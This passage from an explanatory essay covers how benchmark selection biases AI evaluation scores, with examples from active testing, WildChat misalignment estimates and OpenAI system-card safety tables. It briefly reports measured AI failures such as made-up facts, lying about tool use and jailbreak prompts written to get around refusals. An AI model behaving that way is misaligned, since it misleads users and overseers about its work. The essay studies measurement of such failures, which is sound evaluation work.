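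Berrada and colleagues gave the highest selection probabilities to items on which the surrogate and the tested model disagreed most. They recorded these probabilities, so the final score can correct for this form of disagreement sampling. On five text-classification tasks, the method typically reduced the estimate's error by 25% to 50% compared with same-sized random samples. A surrogate with a tenth as many parameters as the tested model still worked well.

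Wrong labels can make active testing fail. On a set of sentences from film reviews, it did poorly when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was both the surrogate and the tested model. Berrada and colleagues checked 136 items where the tested model assigned a very low probability to the recorded label, and found that 67% were mislabelled. A good surrogate predicts that the tested model will be right on such items, so it rarely draws them. When it does draw one, the wrong label makes the answer look like a serious mistake, and the large weight given to rarely drawn items magnifies the error. Removing the 136 items solved the problem. The smaller surrogate had worked on the same data without this fix, so the strongest available model may not be the best one to select with.

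*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same weights gave estimates no better than those from random sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. The surrogate was sometimes confident about items on which the tested model was unsure, so these items had low selection probabilities and therefore large weights.

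Their solution resembles the 10,000-item example. A surrogate answers each question ten times, and the builders divide the pool into five groups by how much its answers vary in meaning. They then sample at random within each group, so every item in a group has the same weight. On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels. On MMLU-Redux, for example, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random.

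The most precise stratified samples take more items from groups that are large or have mixed results. Under Neyman allocation, the ideal number from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the tested model's results within it. In the 10,000-item example, with the second model as the one being tested, this rule would choose about 380 of the failures and 1,520 of the successes, and the standard error would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 points. A sample meant mainly to measure a model's overall accuracy should therefore still consist mostly of the easier items, because there are so many of them.

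Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce the error further with draft labels. A cheap model predicts the label of every item in the pool, which gives a rough score for the tested model on each one. For each item drawn, they subtract a multiple of the difference between its rough score and the pool's average rough score. These differences average zero over the pool, so subtracting a fixed multiple adds no bias even if the draft labels are poor. Good draft labels make the results less variable. If the correlation between the original estimate and the correction were 0.8, the best multiple would reduce the variance by 64%.

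The method also keeps every probability from getting too close to zero by mixing the surrogate's probabilities with a small equal chance for every remaining item. The upper limit on the variance doubles whenever the smallest probability halves. The experiments used image classification and tables of numerical data, so they don't show how much the method would save on open-ended questions for language models.

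### When weighting can't work

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of inclusion. If the builders in the 10,000-item example had kept only the 1,000 failures, they would know that the second model answered 450 of them (45%) correctly, but not how it did on the other 9,000 items. Its accuracy on the full pool could be anywhere from 4.5% to 94.5%.

Adversarial filtering usually leaves easy items with no chance of selection, but builders can fix this if they saved the items they removed. They can draw a random sample of those items, put it through the same expert review as the hard items, and weight it to represent all the removed items. The 10% of easy items that Gupta and colleagues kept would serve this purpose, with each counting ten times. They also removed items that models could answer without seeing the question, and kept no sample of these, so the weighted score would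 describe a pool that excludes them.

Model-in-the-loop collection is harder to correct by weighting. When a physician rewrites the pneumonia item until the model fails, the final version does not come from a fixed pool, and nobody knows the probability that the physician would write it. Saving every attempt would help a little, because builders could sample the attempts that the model answered correctly. But the weighted score would then measure performance on all the questions writers tried while attempting to defeat one particular model, and a different model would have led them to write different questions.

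### A random companion sample

For benchmarks like these, builders can, without using any weights, draw a separate random sample of ordinary cases and report each model's score on it next to the score on the hard items. In the 10,000-item example, 500 random items would measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The score on the hard items stays just as biased, but readers can also see how the model does on cases that nobody chose for their difficulty.

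A companion sample is a poor way to find rare failures. A sample of 500 cases has a 95% chance of including a given kind of failure only if that failure occurs in at least about 0.6% of cases. Builders still need the hard items to study much rarer failures.

The sample should ideally come from real use, but companies usually keep those records private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, June 2026) reports a test at OpenAI of a public substitute, WildChat. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats. Other researchers had picked difficult prompts from it to build benchmarks. Sheahan and Carroll instead took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each.

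A judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as made-up facts or claims of real-world experiences. Sheahan and Carroll compared the failure rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 private conversations per model. On average, the two rates differed by a factor of 3.6, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since the rates of different failures spanned a factor of about 10,000.

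The sample was less reliable for comparing models. Within each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their failure rates in WildChat and in real use. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to work with tools or long tasks, such as lying about tool use, than in the others. WildChat contains little work of that kind, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Random sampling makes the score representative only of the source.

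Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, had been used to test 11 of the same models, and the two rankings of those 11 had a correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why the rankings match so closely. Both tests may mainly reflect common failures, in which case the match is little evidence about the rare failures that Petri targets. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

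## What should be reported alongside the scores?

Most readers can't repeat the selection of cases or reweight the results, so what they can conclude from a score depends on what the benchmark's builders publish with it. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are a good example because OpenAI says it chose hard cases, yet still uses the scores to compare its models. The benchmarks are conversations modelled on real use, in categories such as self-harm, extremism and gore, and the score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's content policies.

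OpenAI adopted a newer set of benchmark cases because an older set had become too easy. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI reported that its recent models handled the older set almost perfectly and said it would soon stop publishing those results. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model in May, says the company built the newer set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". It adds that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

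OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, repeats the caveat and gives new scores for some of the same models.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant (May card) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May card) | GPT-5.3 Instant (August card) | GPT-5.5 Instant (August card) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
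| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 93.4% |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | 81.2% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | 88.8% | 83.6% | 91.4% |

### Absolute failure rates

In May, GPT-5.5 Instant broke the policy in about 30% of the gore conversations. This shows that the model could still fail in this way, but not how often it did so in ordinary use. Suppose it fails in 30% of hard conversations and 0.1% of others. With the same benchmark score, its overall failure rate would be about 0.4% if 1% of ordinary conversations about gore are hard, and about 3.1% if 10% are.

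OpenAI converts one score of this kind into an estimate for ordinary use. Its fairness test measures how much a model's replies differ in harmful stereotypes when the user's name is typically male rather than typically female. The test has over 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten.

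That factor of ten may be right for GPT-4o-mini, but a newer model makes different mistakes. If its biased answers were unrelated to GPT-4o-mini's, it would do about as badly on ordinary prompts as on these, and dividing by ten would understate its bias tenfold. The right factor for a real model is probably between one and ten. OpenAI names the model it used to choose the prompts, so readers can at least see the problem.

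### Comparing a model with its successor

When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the new one "scored better on a set of evals someone built", according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). If the set was built from cases the predecessor failed, the new model has an advantage that OpenAI's caveat about average traffic doesn't cover.

Suppose an old model breaks the policy in 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary conversations, and the builders turn those 1,000 into a benchmark. Its successor also fails in 1,000 of the 100,000, but only 600 of those failures are in the benchmark, so it scores 40%. The other 400 are in conversations the builders left out. The old model scores 0% on its recorded replies and perhaps 25% on a rerun, because of regression to the mean. The successor therefore looks at least 15 points better, although both models fail equally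 often. A successor with 1,400 failures would also score 40% if 800 of them were outside the benchmark.

A significance test doesn't solve this. OpenAI uses an exact paired McNemar test, which takes only the cases that one model handles safely and the other doesn't, and tests whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. In the example, if the two models' successes within the benchmark are unrelated, the successor alone is safe in 300 conversations and the old model alone in 150, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The successor is better on these 1,000 conversations, but the test can't detect that it is worse on the rest.

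A fall in the score is more convincing than a rise, because the selection usually biases scores upward. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and sexual content. If OpenAI chose the cases from the failures of GPT-5.3 Instant or earlier models, the selection should have favoured GPT-5.5 Instant, so the real decline may be larger than the table shows. But OpenAI's description of the selection refers only to "existing models". If these included an early version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the selection would have put GPT-5.5 Instant at a disadvantage instead.

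The number of items matters too. The tables don't give it, but all the extremism scores in both cards fit a set of 53 conversations. GPT-5.5 Instant's drop of almost 6 points in that category would then come from just three conversations, and the exact test would give a p-value of 0.25.

Comparing scores from different cards is even riskier. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% on hate in the May card and 100% in the August card. Comparing the May score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.2% in August would suggest a gain of more than 15 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.8 points below GPT-5.5 Instant in the August card. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and datasets change. To allow comparisons within a card, it lists older models' scores next to the new model's.

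### Where OpenAI acknowledges the bias

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the caveat about average traffic almost word for word. The measure is now the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI says it includes the older models' scores to show relative performance, and reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on these challenging prompts.

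OpenAI is more explicit about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It says it expects GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often than Astra because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, which helps show that Astra hasn't just learned to resist one attacker's style. But the comparison is still unfair to the older models if both attackers targeted them.

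The hallucination results in the August card offer a better check. One set of prompts comes from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Another is meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and a third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set. If much of the gain on the first set had come from selecting past failures, the gain on the second should have been smaller. OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier models these users had used, so the first set may not have put GPT-5.5 Instant at a disadvantage.

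Results on hard cases can also differ from results in ordinary use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of safe replies fell from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. The simulations may exaggerate the problem, or the failures may be too rare to show up in a trial. Publishing both results lets readers see that it is still unclear which explanation is right.

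For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how often the model produces disallowed content in traffic resembling real use. The commentator thezvi welcomed this change in a review titled *GPT-5.6*, arguing that typical performance matters more than whether someone can provoke a hateful statement. That is reasonable for hateful statements, but a rare failure in a conversation about suicide can be very serious, so the hard cases are still necessary.

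### Two defences against the charge of circularity

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad et al., 2026) responds directly to the objection. GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's 57,750 engineering questions and their reference answers. Three other models scored the answers of seven tested models against those references on a five-point scale. GPT-5 scored highest at 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31, and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest at 2.96.

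Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and so don't change the ranking. This would be true only if every model were equally likely to make the same errors. If GPT-5 Mini uses the wrong formula and GPT-5 does too, the judges will reward GPT-5 and penalize a model that uses the right one.

They also argue that the generator, tested models and judges "share no training pipeline". But GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, and each of the three judges is related to at least one tested model. The ranking stayed the same whichever judge they used, which is good evidence that no judge's bias towards particular models determined it. Changing the judge can't remove a bias in the reference answers, though, because all three judges were given the same ones.

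Their other two arguments use agreement between models to check the references. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, which Naser and colleagues take as a sign that those references are sound. The leading models scored 3 or less on only 1.7%, and the paper treats this as an upper limit on the share of invented or false references. The true share could be higher, because a mistake that these models share with GPT-5 Mini earns a high score and is not counted.

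A random check by engineers would put an upper limit on the error rate. If they reviewed 300 references and found no errors, the true rate would probably be below about 1%. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample. For now, their results support the large gap between the strongest and weakest models, but GPT-5's 0.17-point lead could partly reflect its resemblance to the model that wrote the answers.

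In *RPC-Bench*, models only assist and people make the final decisions, so a model's draft becomes a label only if a person accepts it. Those people aren't told which model wrote each draft, which prevents favouritism towards a company, but the draft could still anchor their judgement.

A random sample of questions that people had also answered without seeing any drafts would give a fairer test of whether drafting answers raised the two models' scores than comparing their scores on human-written and model-drafted answers. Annotators wrote their own answer when neither draft was good enough, so the questions with human-written answers are probably harder for the two models.

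### Publishing the score before disputes are settled

Medical researchers often publish a new test's results from before anyone re-examined the disagreements, as Pryce and colleagues did for their respiratory test. AI benchmark builders can similarly report the model's score against the original labels, its score against the revised labels, and how many disputes were settled for and against the model.

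For the earlier benchmark of 1,000 yes/no items, the builders should publish both the original score of 82% and the revised score of 86%. They should also report that experts reviewed the 180 items where the model and the label disagreed, and sided with the model on 40 and with the label on 140. Readers could then see that the increase came entirely from reviewing the model's apparent mistakes.

If some disputes remain open, the builders can report the score as a range. Suppose the experts side with the model on 35 items and the label on 115, and can't settle the other 30. The score is then between 85.5% and 88.5%. The model's true accuracy, 80%, is below that range because nobody has checked the items on which the model and the label agree.

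With GPT-5.5, OpenAI published a score of 86.8% on hate and noted that the flagged replies did not violate its policy. Reporting both is more informative than replacing the score with 100%, since the grader may also have misjudged some replies that passed.

### What builders should disclose

| What to report | The error it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| The selecting model and its version | Treating its score, or a close relative's, as a fair comparison with other models |
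| The selection rule, including the number of runs | Misjudging whether the selection raised or lowered the score |
| The size of the candidate pool and the share kept | Reading the failure rate on hard cases as the rate on all cases |
| What annotators saw before they chose a label | Mistaking agreement with a suggested answer for accuracy |
| Results with and without the selecting model | Letting one model's own mistakes distort an average or a ranking |
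| A rerun of the selecting model on the kept items | Counting a recovery from bad luck as progress |
| Results on unselected items | Overlooking a new model's failures outside the benchmark |

One sentence is often enough to explain a selection rule. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI disclosed that it had removed jailbreak examples on which all of its models were consistently safe. A reader can infer that the test would miss a later model's failures on those examples.

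Companies can provide all of this without releasing private conversations. If people wrote the items against a model and there was no fixed pool, the builders can report the number of attempts instead, as Phan and colleagues did for *Humanity's Last Exam*. For a benchmark like the earlier example with a pool of 10,000 items, the statement might read:

> The builders ran Model A (version 2.1) once on each of 10,000 items and kept the 1,000 it got wrong. Experts had already labelled every item without seeing a model's answer. Other experts, who saw neither the labels nor any model's answers, later relabelled a random 200 of the kept items and disagreed with six of the original labels. All scores use the original labels. On a rerun, Model A scored 20% on the kept items. Model B, which comes from another company and took no part in the selection, scored 45%. The five models tested averaged 43%,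 or 49% without Model A. On 500 items drawn at random from the whole pool, Models A and B each scored 90%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Scores on the kept items do not measure overall accuracy, and the selection puts Model A at a disadvantage. Comparisons between Model A and other models, including its successors, should use the random sample.
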